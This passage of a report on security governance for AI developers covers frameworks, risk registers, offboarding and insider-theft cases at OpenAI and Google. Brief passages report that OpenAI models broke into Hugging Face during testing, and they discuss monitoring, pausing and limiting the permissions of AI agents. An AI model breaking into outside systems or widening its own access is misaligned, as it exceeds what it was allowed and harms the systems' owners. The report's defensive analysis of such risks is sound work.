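A larger company can have a similar problem despite years of experience. ENISA's bottom layer is ICT security, so a company with a good ICT programme might conclude that it is ready for the AI supplement, even if its guards and personnel department belong to no security programme. Or its general programme may be complete except for a new AI cluster, because the company set the programme's scope before building the cluster. Following IDM's advice to revisit existing security with AI "explicitly inside the system boundary" would reveal that omission.

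### Choosing a combination

For most organisations, a general framework plus an AI supplement is the better choice. ISO/IEC 27001 is a practical base because it covers every domain and many customers already recognise it. The ETSI standard or, once it is final, NIST's Cyber AI Profile can supply the AI measures. A small organisation that has no security programme and doesn't want to combine documents could use the AI Controls Matrix instead.

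A company that only uses AI supplied by someone else can usually stop there. Its main remaining task is to find out which framework the supplier follows and which domains that framework omits. A hospital that rents a chatbot, for example, should ask who vets the supplier's administrators, because neither its own programme nor the ETSI standard is likely to cover that.

A frontier developer needs more, and can use the RAND benchmarks for its chosen security levels to set the strength of each ISO/IEC 27001 control. If it expects to need SL5, it should read the SL5 draft's requirements for buildings and hardware now, even if it isn't ready to adopt the rest. For data centres, the Foundation for American Innovation similarly suggests starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and recording where the networks that connect AI chips need something different. The developer must also meet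 the legal rules, but apart from duties to report and publish, these add little for a company already at RAND's level 3 or above.

Whatever the combination, the company would benefit from redrawing the table for its own documents, listing every control it has adopted, including those from the general programme, under the domain that would carry it out. If the personnel column contains only training, or the physical column only a fire alarm, the company can see the gap before it pays for an audit.

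## Governance: putting the domains under one authority

A company that finds a gap in its protection needs someone with the authority and money to close it, and governance has to settle whose job that is. If nobody screens contractors, for example, the personnel department may think the job belongs to purchasing, purchasing may leave it to the agency that supplies the contractors, and the head of ICT security may not know about the problem.

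ISO arranges protective security in three levels. The examples in the table apply them to an unreleased training method.

| Level | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Principles that guide the board and senior executives | Controls should be proportionate to the risk |
| Management | The security domains | Each domain's manager works out how a thief could get the method through that domain |
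| Implementation, operations and review | Risk management | Staff restrict the repository, shield a meeting room and check that both measures work |

ISO lists six principles, including that security is everyone's responsibility and that it should support the organisation's work. Few executives would disagree with any of them, so they won't settle a budget dispute, and the organisation needs people with defined powers to do that.

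### The security executive and the asset owners

ISO recommends that every organisation appoint a responsible security executive as the "single point of responsibility" for security risk in all domains. This person should belong to top management or have direct access to it. In a company of 40 people, this might be the chief operating officer, who spends a few hours a week on security.

Direct access matters because security findings are often unwelcome. Suppose the head of security reports to the head of IT and discovers that IT administrators share a password. The head of security must first report this to the person it embarrasses. If the problem is a broken fence or a weak hiring process, the head of IT may welcome the report but has no power to fix the problem.

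The chief executive and board can delegate the work, but they remain accountable for the outcome. If they refuse to pay for vetting and someone hired under false pretenses then steals the weights, they can't put all the blame on the security executive.

Each asset also needs an owner, a named person responsible for it. The owner of a training method might be the head of training research, who knows which staff need it and how much a rival would gain from it. The security executive knows more about attackers and controls. ISO therefore expects the executive to guide owners through decisions about their assets and consult them before adding controls.

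ISO is less clear about who wins a disagreement. It gives the security executive final authority over the organisation's "security footing", but another of its principles is that top management owns the risks. One way to reconcile the two is to limit how much risk each person may accept. For example, an asset owner might accept a possible loss of up to $1 million and the security executive up to $20 million, while anything larger goes to the chief executive. Whoever accepts a risk signs for it and sets an expiry date for the acceptance. Without such limits, a head of research whose success depends on fast progress has a good reason to accept too much risk.

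### One risk assessment across the domains

ISO says risk assessments should produce "a single and coordinated picture" of the organisation's security risks. Many organisations record risks in a register, which lists each risk with its controls and the people responsible. If every department keeps its own register, nobody can compare risks across domains.

Suppose a training method is worth $50 million to a company, and two teams ask for money to protect it. The figures are invented.

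| Proposal | Yearly chance of theft by this route now | Chance with the proposal | Expected loss avoided per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network monitoring tool | 4% | 3% | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Contractor vetting | 3% | 1% | $1 million | $400,000 |

The joint assessment favours vetting, which avoids twice the expected loss at 40 percent of the cost. Someone who looked only at the size of each risk would pay for the network tool first. In practice the percentages would be guesses, but this ranking can survive a large error. If vetting reduced the contractor risk only to 2 percent, it would still avoid as much loss as the tool for less money. The comparison leaves out other assets that network monitoring probably protects, and a full assessment would count those in the tool's favour.

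ISO also asks analysts to consider how reliable their information is and how fast it changes, both of which are important for AI developers. A method that gives a two-month lead in January may be worthless in March if a rival publishes something similar, and the company should then move the money spent protecting it elsewhere.

The finished register describes the company's weaknesses, so it needs protection too. ISO warns that assessments of personnel risk can be particularly sensitive. Domain managers need to see the entries that involve them, but only the security executive and a few others need the whole register.

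### A joint register entry for a departing researcher

Suppose a researcher who knows an unreleased training method gives four weeks' notice. The risk is that she takes the method to a competitor or a foreign state, on purpose or by accident. The register entry might look like this, where day 0 is the day she resigns and day 28 is her last day.

| Domain | Control | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
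| Governance | Decide whether she still needs the method for her work | Head of training research | Day 0 |
| Personnel | Tell the other departments that she is leaving | Head of personnel | Day 0 |
| Personnel | Hold an exit interview that names the method | Head of personnel | Day 25 |
| ICT | End her access to the method's repository | Head of ICT security | Day 0 |
| ICT | Review her downloads from the previous 60 days | Head of ICT security | Day 3 |
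| ICT | Close her accounts and change any shared keys she knows | Head of ICT security | Day 28, at the hour she leaves |
| Physical | End her badge's access to the research area | Site security manager | Day 0 |
| Physical | Collect her badge, laptop and notebooks | Site security manager | Day 28 |
| Information | Remove her from the compartment's list, meetings and chat channels | Compartment administrator | Day 0 |
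| Information | Write down which parts of the method she knows | Compartment administrator | Day 20 |

The controls are ordinary, and most companies already have some of them. The joint entry adds the links between them. The ICT team can't end her access until the personnel department reports the resignation. If personnel sends a list of leavers only on Mondays, someone who resigns on a Tuesday keeps her access for six more days. The exit interview on day 25 is much more useful if the interviewer already has the list of what she knows, so the compartment administrator has to finish that list by day 20.

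The head of research may object that she needs the repository to hand over her work, which is a legitimate reason to postpone some deadlines. The company could let her read the repository for another week but not copy files from it, and have the ICT team check her activity again at the end. The register should record this so that the site manager doesn't lock her out of the research area in the meantime.

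Most people who resign don't intend to steal anything. If the company follows the same steps for everyone with access to such a method, it doesn't have to treat this researcher as a suspect. Only the people who review the downloads need to see the results.

The entry should stay open after day 28 because she still remembers the method. No control removes that risk, so its owner has to accept what remains. The security executive could review the entry after six months and close it once the method is public or obsolete.

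Her case also depends on what the personnel department may share. ISO recommends that the department give the security team authorised information, such as changes of role, conflicts of interest and travel to high-risk places. It also lists mental health indicators and attitudes to the workplace, which call for more caution. Many countries restrict the use of medical information, and a manager could describe an employee's criticism of the company as a bad attitude. The company's lawyers should decide in advance which items the security team may receive and for what purpose.

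### The security plan

A security plan sets out what the organisation will do over the next few years about the risks listed in the register. According to ISO, the plan should cover the main risks, the amount of risk the organisation will accept, the controls, and how the domains will respond together if the threat changes.

A joint plan can prevent expensive delays. Suppose a company needs nine months to build a secure research area and six months to vet the 60 people who will work there. If vetting starts only when the area is finished, the area stands empty for six months. Starting by month three avoids that wait, but someone has to tell the vetting team about the construction, which may not happen when each domain plans alone.

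The plan must include any controls that the law requires, but ISO warns that these may not reduce the risk enough. For example, the security clause in California's SB 53 mentions only cybersecurity.

### Shared incident reports

ISO recommends one process for reporting and investigating incidents in all domains. Suppose a researcher tells reception on Tuesday that she has lost her badge. On Wednesday the ICT team sees ten failed attempts to log in to her account, and on Thursday a colleague tells the personnel department that a stranger at a conference asked about her work. Each department might treat its report as minor, but someone who read all three would suspect a connection and check who had used the badge.

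To connect such reports, the company needs a reliable way to tell when they concern the same person. ISO recommends giving each employee and outside worker one unique identifier. If the badge system lists someone as "A. Martin" and the network lists them as "amartin2", an analyst has to match the records by hand and will sometimes match the wrong people.

The same identifier helps with access lists. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies to regularly check that each compartment's list of authorised people matches both the computer permissions and the door settings. Reviewers can then spot anyone who has been taken off the list but can still open the door.

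A small team can look for connections between reports and pass each case to the people who need it, so a single process doesn't require everyone to read every report.

### Supplier obligations

Under ISO's guidelines, a supplier counts as part of the organisation's own security. Suppliers should contribute to the risk assessment where needed and meet the security obligations in their contracts. Each domain therefore has requirements to add to the contract before the organisation signs it. For example, the physical security manager may want to limit who enters a server hall, while the information security team may want proof that the supplier will delete its copies of the organisation's data when the contract ends.

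Deadlines for reporting incidents need particular care when suppliers have their own suppliers, because the delays add up. If each company has 72 hours to inform its customer, a developer might not hear about a break-in at its cloud provider's subcontractor for six days. The 2026 Fireworks breaches involved such a chain, from a cloud provider to Fireworks and then to Fireworks' customers. A 24-hour limit for each company would reduce the maximum delay to two days. The developer could also ask for the subcontractor to report to it directly.

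A small developer has little chance of changing a large cloud provider's standard contract. It can still compare providers' terms and use its risk register to record any obligation the provider won't accept. Someone then has to either find another control, such as keeping the encryption keys in-house, or sign to accept the risk.

### Reviews after a change

An annual review is too slow for some changes. If a company reviews its security each January and a new threat appears in February, the assessment stays out of date for 11 months. ISO lists events that can call for an earlier review, including incidents, new threats, signs that a control isn't working, and changes in technology or in an outside party's security. The December 2026 announcement about weak cryptography and a cloud provider's change of owner would both qualify.

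The security executive can assign someone to watch for each kind of event. The purchasing department is likely to hear first about a supplier's new owner, but may not realise that this matters for security. Regular reviews are still necessary, partly because maturity scores and outside audits can reveal problems that no single event would.

### One head of security or several

A company with one responsible security executive can put the guards, vetting staff and network specialists below that person in one department with one head, or keep separate heads who coordinate through a committee.

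A single head can act faster. Suppose a sensor detects at two in the morning that someone has opened a server rack, while an administrator on holiday appears to be logging in. One duty officer with authority over both systems can lock the doors and suspend the account. If the domains have separate heads, the network manager may first have to contact the site manager. A committee that meets monthly can't help during the incident, although it could have appointed a joint duty officer beforehand.

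A single head can also move money between domains. When two departments disagree about who should pay to secure an electronic lock, a committee may postpone the decision for months because either side can block it.

One argument for separate heads is that nobody is an expert in every domain. A network engineer in charge of all security may see most problems as network problems, and a former intelligence officer may see them as espionage. At RAND's 2025 workshop, specialists' views on measures such as shielded rooms varied with their backgrounds. A single head who controls the guards, the logs and the staff files is also an attractive target for recruitment by an adversary and could more easily hide a mistake, whereas separate heads can check one another's work.

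The large AI developers have divided responsibility for security among several people. Constantin reports that OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas its global head of corporate security in August 2025. According to AsiaOne, the product executive Thibault Sottiaux leads a project to secure the company's internal systems. This can work if both answer to someone who can settle their disputes. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board, and Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include a former deputy director of the CIA. A board member can question executives and vote on their plans, while an advisory council can offer experience but can't replace an executive who answers for the results.

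For a large developer, the best choice is probably to keep specialist heads and put one executive above them who controls the whole security budget. A joint duty team can handle urgent incidents. The specialist heads should also be able to speak to the board without the executive present, so that the board doesn't have only the executive's view of their own performance. A small company may have enough work for only one head of security, who can hire outside specialists for subjects such as shielding.

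### Contractors and cloud providers

Some people and systems don't fit into any one domain. The table lists a proposed owner for each, meaning the person who is accountable for it when departments disagree.

| Case | Why responsibility is unclear | Owner | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | An agency employs the person, purchasing signs the contract and a team directs the work | The team leader who directs the work | Personnel security sets the checks; asset owners approve access |
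| Cloud provider | The ICT team rents the computers, but the provider guards the building and hires its staff | The head of infrastructure | Each domain supplies contract terms; the security executive approves exceptions |
| AI agent | The ICT team creates the account, but an employee sets the tasks | The employee who sets the tasks | Asset owners approve access; the ICT team enforces it |

The team leader is a better owner for a contractor than the purchasing department because the team leader knows when the work changes. A contractor hired to repair a database may be writing training code six months later, work that could require different checks. Purchasing may not find out until the contract comes up for renewal.

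The head of infrastructure usually has good technical contacts at the cloud provider but may know little about guards or vetting. The site security manager and the head of personnel should therefore review the provider's answers in their own fields. The owner's job is to get the answers and make sure somebody deals with the bad ones.

### AI agents

An AI agent reads documents, writes code and sends messages as a member of staff would, but it has a machine account, like a backup program, and no personnel record. When the researcher leaves on day 28, closing her account may not stop an agent she set up under a separate account.

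The number of agents without owners could grow quickly. If a company has 3,000 employees who each run five agents, 15,000 agents need owners. If 15 percent of the staff leave in a year, 2,250 agents lose their owners, and internal transfers add more.

In October 2026, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat frontier models as insider risks (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). His reason was that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be taken over by an attacker, not that the models are malicious. Companies already handle powerful insiders by establishing who they are, limiting their privileges, logging their actions and containing them. Nadella wrote that companies must "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", and he wants them to apply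 the same measures to AI through controls outside the model.

A supplier may provide the model, but the company using it decides what the model can access. Nadella adds that a supplier's assurances don't relieve the company of responsibility. An agent shouldn't be able to widen its own permissions. If it needs another folder, the agent's owner has to ask the folder's owner, as a human colleague would.

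The comparison between agents and insiders is limited because personnel controls, such as interviewing an employee, offering help with a debt or threatening legal action, don't work on an agent. A company therefore has to rely more on restricting the agent's access. This is a reason to give an agent narrower permissions than its owner has, even when the owner is fully trusted.

Microsoft sells both AI agents and software that controls access, so Nadella's advice suits its business. The advice is still sensible, but a company that buys the model, the agent and the access controls from Microsoft would have less separation than he recommends.

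Some of RAND's measures already fit agents. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for monitoring that learns the normal behaviour of service accounts (accounts that programs use) as well as of people, and for administrative privileges that expire automatically after a set period. At level 4, developers who work with sensitive insights may not use coding assistants that run on an outside supplier's computers, so any assistant they use must run in-house, which makes its ownership clear.

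A company can add a rule that an agent stops when its owner leaves or changes teams, unless a named colleague takes it over. That colleague must already have permission to access everything the agent can. Nadella also wants an authorised person to be able to pause a model at any time, even in the middle of a task. The owner will sometimes be asleep or on a plane, so the duty team needs this power too.

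### Speed against security

Security controls take time that product teams would rather spend on the next model. AsiaOne reported that some of the OpenAI employees who had warned senior leaders about security concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

According to a letter from 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, that it was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that slower testing would delay the models' release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, notes that the letter relies on reporting by *The New York Times* for this reply.

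OpenAI later ran new monitors on a replay of the Hugging Face incident and said the monitors flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The replay was an easy test because the people who built the monitors knew what had happened, but the result suggests that better monitoring could have given the company time to act.

In August 2026, Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve the company's security infrastructure, according to one person who spoke to AsiaOne. OpenAI told AsiaOne that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. The reassignment is some evidence that management now takes the problem seriously. It may also mean that earlier investment was too low, although the threat to OpenAI has probably grown.

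Management is sometimes right to choose speed. A control that delays a release by three months to prevent a minor leak may not be worth it. But if the decision is informal, nobody can later tell whether executives weighed the risk or ignored it. A written acceptance would name the risk, the person who accepted it and the date when the company must either fix the problem or decide again.

Early decisions also reduce the conflict. Suppose a release is eight weeks away and its monitoring takes three weeks to build. If the security executive requires monitoring at the start, engineers can build it alongside their other work and keep the release date. If the requirement comes up in the final week, the chief executive has to choose between a delay of at least two weeks and a release without monitoring. By then customers may be expecting the product, and the security executive will probably lose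 the argument.

### Secrecy against raising concerns

Secrecy rules can discourage people from reporting problems, since a useful report about a secret project will usually contain some secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat whistleblower protection as a security measure. From level 2, they call for ways to report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, "without fear of reprisal". Such protection improves security as well as fairness, because the first person to notice that an administrator is copying files is often a colleague, who may keep quiet if the administrator is also her manager.

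Their measure doesn't settle how far staff may share concerns about a model's behaviour outside the company. That question became important at OpenAI in October 2026, when news emerged that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it.

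OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't disclose the specific reasons (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

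The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI told him it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Wang said she was told she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department never completed her request to remove it.

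These accounts don't establish who is right. Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak because many people use them for private conversations, but using them also destroys the record that could clear someone. A company can reasonably ban them for work, as long as it tells staff before it punishes anyone. If Wang's account is accurate, OpenAI failed to remove access that she had asked to give up, then held her use of it against her. A register entry that named an owner and a deadline for removing the access could have prevented that dispute.

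The dismissals may discourage reports even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Employees know that the company dismissed people who had worked with an outside evaluator, but not exactly why. In an open letter, the three wrote that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI. The House members asked the company to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. An unlimited promise would go too far, because it could protect someone who sent an outside group a complete training method along with a genuine concern.

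California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The list does not include private research groups, so staff who want to consult one depend largely on the company's own rules.

A developer can make those rules much clearer by listing the outside evaluators that staff may talk to, the kinds of information each may receive and the channel to use. Staff who aren't sure whether a document is safe to share should be able to get a written answer from a reviewer within a day or two. When the company investigates an employee for a possible breach, it should give them the reasons in writing and let someone outside their chain of command make the decision. The security executive shouldn't be the only person who receives whistleblowers'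 reports, since some reports will be about the security department.

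## What attackers gain when a domain is left out

A company that can't afford to secure every domain at once may put one off and strengthen the others. How much this helps an attacker depends on whether one route is enough to reach the asset or the attack needs several steps in a row.

### When one route is enough

Suppose attackers have four routes to a company's asset, one in each domain, and try each route once a year. In three domains, the company's controls limit each attempt to a 10 percent chance of success. In the fourth, personnel security, the company has no controls, so a recruiter who approaches its staff succeeds half the time. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently.

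The asset stays safe for the year only if all four attempts fail. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 36 percent, which leaves a 64 percent chance of at least one breach. The table compares two ways to spend next year's money.

| Spending | Physical | Personnel | ICT | Information | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 64% |
| Better ICT security | 10% | 50% | 5% | 10% | 62% |
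| New personnel security | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 34% |

Even perfect ICT security would leave the chance of a breach at about 60 percent, because the recruiter doesn't have to defeat it. The company may still choose the ICT upgrade, because when a domain has no staff, nobody requests a budget for it.

The result depends on how often attacks through the uncovered route succeed. If they succeeded less than about 15 percent of the time, halving the ICT figure would reduce the total more than covering the gap would. The independence assumption matters less. If attackers who succeed on one route also tend to succeed on the others, the starting chance is between 50 and 64 percent, and adding personnel security is still the better choice.

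### When an attack needs several steps

Some attacks work only if several controls fail together. To steal weights on an encrypted drive, for example, a thief might have to enter the server hall, leave with the drive before the guards arrive, and obtain the key. If each step has an independent 20 percent chance of success, the whole attack has a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, chance. If the company drops one control, so that the step it protected against always succeeds, the chance rises to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent.

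The 4 percent risk with two controls applies to a single attempt. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 34 percent with two controls, compared with about 8 percent with all three. Losing a stronger control would increase the risk by a larger factor. If one step had succeeded only 5 percent of the time, removing its control would make the attack 20 times as likely to succeed, instead of five times.

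The assumption that the steps are independent is least realistic when the thief is an insider. A technician with a badge for the hall and a legitimate reason to carry drives out has already completed two of the three steps, so the chance of success is 20 percent. A company that skips personnel security may therefore lose the benefit of several controls at once, including some in other domains.

### How one gap weakens the other domains

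Encryption depends on personnel security. It stops people who don't have the key, but a bribed employee with permission to open a file can still read it. Strong login checks and badge readers also let that employee in, because they only confirm identity. A rule that two people must approve a transfer still helps, unless the company has vetted neither of them and both work for the same adversary. The most useful remaining defences are compartments and, for model weights, upload limits.

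Without physical security, upload limits lose much of their value because an attacker can carry a drive out of the building. Restricting who is invited to a meeting doesn't stop someone from hiding a microphone in the room, and vetting staff doesn't help if a stranger can walk in. Encryption still protects a drive that is switched off, as long as the key isn't in the same building.

If ICT security is missing, an intruder can work from another country without getting past a guard or being hired. The intruder may also be able to open electronic locks or delete camera footage, which weakens physical security too. Access lists work only if people choose to follow them, since no software enforces them. Investigators looking into an employee's conduct have no reliable logs to check. Secrets that staff have never put on a computer are still fairly safe, but few AI developers can keep their secrets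 off computers.

A gap in information security is harder to notice because the other teams can keep working without knowing which information matters most. The network team, for example, can't tell an alarming download from a routine one. An attacker also has more people to target, perhaps any of 1,000 employees with access instead of the 30 who need the information. Controls that protect everything equally, such as perimeter fences and login checks, still work, but the company may be spending much of its security budget on protecting things nobody would steal.

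Without governance, an attacker can get through a gap between specialists' controls even when each control works as designed. For example, a dismissed contractor's badge may stay active because each department expected another to cancel it. Attackers also gain time because nobody connects warning signs from different departments.

The most damaging gap depends on the asset. For weights, it is probably a gap in ICT security, because weights sit on servers that a remote intruder may be able to reach. For training techniques, a gap in personnel or information security could be just as damaging as one in ICT security. Of the 44 routes in RAND's 2026 catalogue of threats to insights, 24 lie mainly outside ICT security.

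### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and legal US resident, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. US prosecutors and the FBI allege that he hid a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. He has pleaded not guilty.

According to a court filing described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), Alfozan exchanged frequent messages during 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was recruiting him for a planned AI project in Saudi Arabia. In May 2026 this person wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did, and Alfozan allegedly answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. The reported messages concern a job and include no request to record anyone.

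About six weeks before the recorder appeared, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI agent that OpenAI staff use at work which rooms could hold at least six people, which ones hosted important meetings, and where outside partners usually met (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). The room he allegedly chose hosted leadership meetings and briefings with government officials.

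Only executives and their assistants could reserve that room, and the US Department of Justice says Alfozan had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there. The room had no camera inside at the time, but cameras elsewhere in OpenAI's offices showed him near it on ten days in September, including from 2:18 to 6:30 p.m. on the 28th. OpenAI later concluded that someone installed the recorder around then.

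Staff found the recorder on 30 September, about two days later, plugged into the back of a television and wrapped in toilet paper. ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it used its own AI models to examine the device and work out who had planted it. The company told the FBI. By 5 October the room had a camera, which filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. That same day, security staff found a second recording board in a bag he had left in a printer room. Federal authorities arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

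The public doesn't know whether the recorder captured any conversations. Gioino reports that OpenAI copied the memory card but that none of its files were readable. OpenAI has said it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

| Alleged step | Domain | What happened to the control |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider recruits him for a job abroad | Personnel | Unknown whether he had to report the contact, or did |
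| He asks an internal AI agent about meeting rooms | Information and ICT | Nothing stopped the questions; unknown whether they raised an alert |
| He enters the room and hides the recorder | Physical | Failed; the rule against entry did not keep him out |
| The recorder runs for about two days | Physical and information | Unknown whether it captured anything |
| Staff find the recorder | Physical | Worked |
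| OpenAI traces it to him | Physical and ICT | Worked, with camera footage and AI models |
| He returns to check on it | Physical | Worked; the new camera filmed him |

If the allegations are true, the clearest failure was in controlling entry to the room. A reservation system controls who can book a room, but it doesn't keep people out when the room is empty. If the door had no badge reader, adding one would cost little compared with the value of what executives discuss inside.

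The questions to the AI agent would have been hard to catch in advance. New employees often ask about meeting rooms, and someone whose desk is near one will walk past it every day. An alert for either behavior would mostly flag innocent people. Seeing both from the same person is more informative, particularly if that person has no reason to use the room, but the people who run the AI agent would have to compare records with the people who watch the cameras.

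It would help to know how staff found the recorder. If it was through a routine search, they would probably find the next one too, but if somebody only looked behind the television because the picture had failed, another could stay there for months.

It is also uncertain whether the case involves a foreign state. Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one count of intercepting, or trying to intercept, private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or theft of trade secrets. They cited the Saudi consulate's offer to help arrange his bail when arguing that he might flee. Consulates often help citizens under arrest, so the offer is weak evidence about who wanted the recordings.

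In October Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held until trial as a flight risk. In late November the judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" under discussion at that point, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted they had found no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work for the Saudi government. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation had finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Court proceedings are due to start in January 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026).

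### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. Some details of how he did it come only from the indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024).

According to the indictment, Google had controls in every domain. It had guards, cameras on most entrances, and badge readers that restricted some floors to particular staff. Employees signed confidentiality agreements, took security training and promised not to do competing work. On the network, Google required two-factor login, monitored certain data transfers and logged staff activity. It limited sensitive files to people whose jobs involved them.

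Google also joined some of its domains by putting badge and login records in one database, which software and analysts checked for signs of malicious activity. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another, the security team would get an alert. It also limited network access for staff travelling to certain countries, including China.

Ding started work at Google in May 2019 and had permission to read files about the data centre system because he wrote software for it. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account, using a method that helped him avoid immediate detection, and he continued for just over 11 months. Within weeks of the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. He spent five months in China from October 2022 and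 took part in meetings to raise money for the start-up. By May 2023 he had also founded his own company, and he did not tell Google about either one.

Google noticed another upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier files. He then booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and resigned.

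Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a company. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Investigators also watched footage from his building's entrance and saw a colleague scanning his badge on days when Ding was in China. The FBI searched for evidence on 6 January, the day before his flight.

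| Step | Domain | What happened to the control |
|---|---|---|
| Ding reads the secret files | Information | Worked as designed; his job required access |
| He copies files for 11 months | ICT | Monitoring failed, but the logs survived |
| He works for two other companies | Personnel | Failed; the ban and the training did not stop him |
| A colleague scans his badge | Physical | The badge record was false; camera footage exposed it later |
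| He uploads more files in December 2023 | ICT | Worked within six days |
| He signs a statement that he has deleted everything | Governance | Failed; Google found the older uploads only three weeks later |
| He prepares to leave | Personnel and ICT | Worked in part; Google locked his laptop before his last day |

Google discovered the first upload about 19 months after it happened. Transfer monitoring alone had not been enough to reveal it. Investigators found it after news about Ding's outside business led them back to network records they already had.

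The three weeks after the interview probably mattered most. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, trial evidence showed that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer in December 2023, after he had signed the statement and less than two weeks before he resigned. A full search of his history on the day of the interview might have let Google act before the download.

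How far back such a search goes also matters. A company that reviews only the last 60 days when somebody resigns would have caught Ding's December upload but missed the much larger set of uploads that ended almost eight months before he left. Sixty days may be enough for a routine departure, but once an employee has admitted to uploading confidential files, the review should go back as far as the logs do.

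Even then, the first count may be low. The 2024 indictment mentioned more than 500 files. A year later, *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, put the number at more than 1,000.

Google's combined database also had a weakness, because comparing badge and login records works only if the badge record shows where the employee is. A colleague can falsify that record by scanning the employee's badge. The camera footage was better evidence, but nobody had a reason to watch it until late December. The indictment doesn't establish whether the colleague who helped Ding knew what he was doing, so the help may have been an ordinary favour.

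The jury convicted Ding on 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade secret convictions stand, and each carries a maximum of ten years in prison. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

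Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". This assessment helped Ding on the espionage charges. But if a disorganised thief could copy files for 11 months at a company with Google's resources, an insider with professional help might do so for longer against similar controls.

### The Fireworks breach

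Attackers can also benefit from a gap in another company's protection. In October 2026, for example, criminals reached the AI infrastructure company Fireworks through its cloud provider, Greig reported.

| Step | Domain | What happened to the control |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers break into the cloud provider | ICT, at the provider | Failed |
| They move on to Fireworks's development machines | ICT, at both companies | Failed; the systems were not separate enough |
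| Fireworks relies on the provider's security | Governance | Unknown what the contract required or whether anyone checked |

Fireworks's own office guards and staff vetting had little chance of stopping this attack. The case supports treating suppliers as part of a company's own security, but it doesn't show that Fireworks neglected governance. Even when a customer checks a provider's controls and writes a good contract, the provider can still have a software flaw that neither company knows about.

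### Whether a missing domain caused the losses

A weak domain can be blamed for the loss from a breach only if the domain was missing or badly deficient beforehand, a reasonable control in it would have stopped the attack, and the attacker would not simply have used another route.

None of the three cases meets all these conditions on the public evidence. Google had controls in every domain. OpenAI had cameras and rules about the room. A better lock might have kept the recorder out, but the person who planted it could have picked another room. In the Fireworks case, no one could blame governance without knowing both the cause of the first break-in and the terms of the contract.

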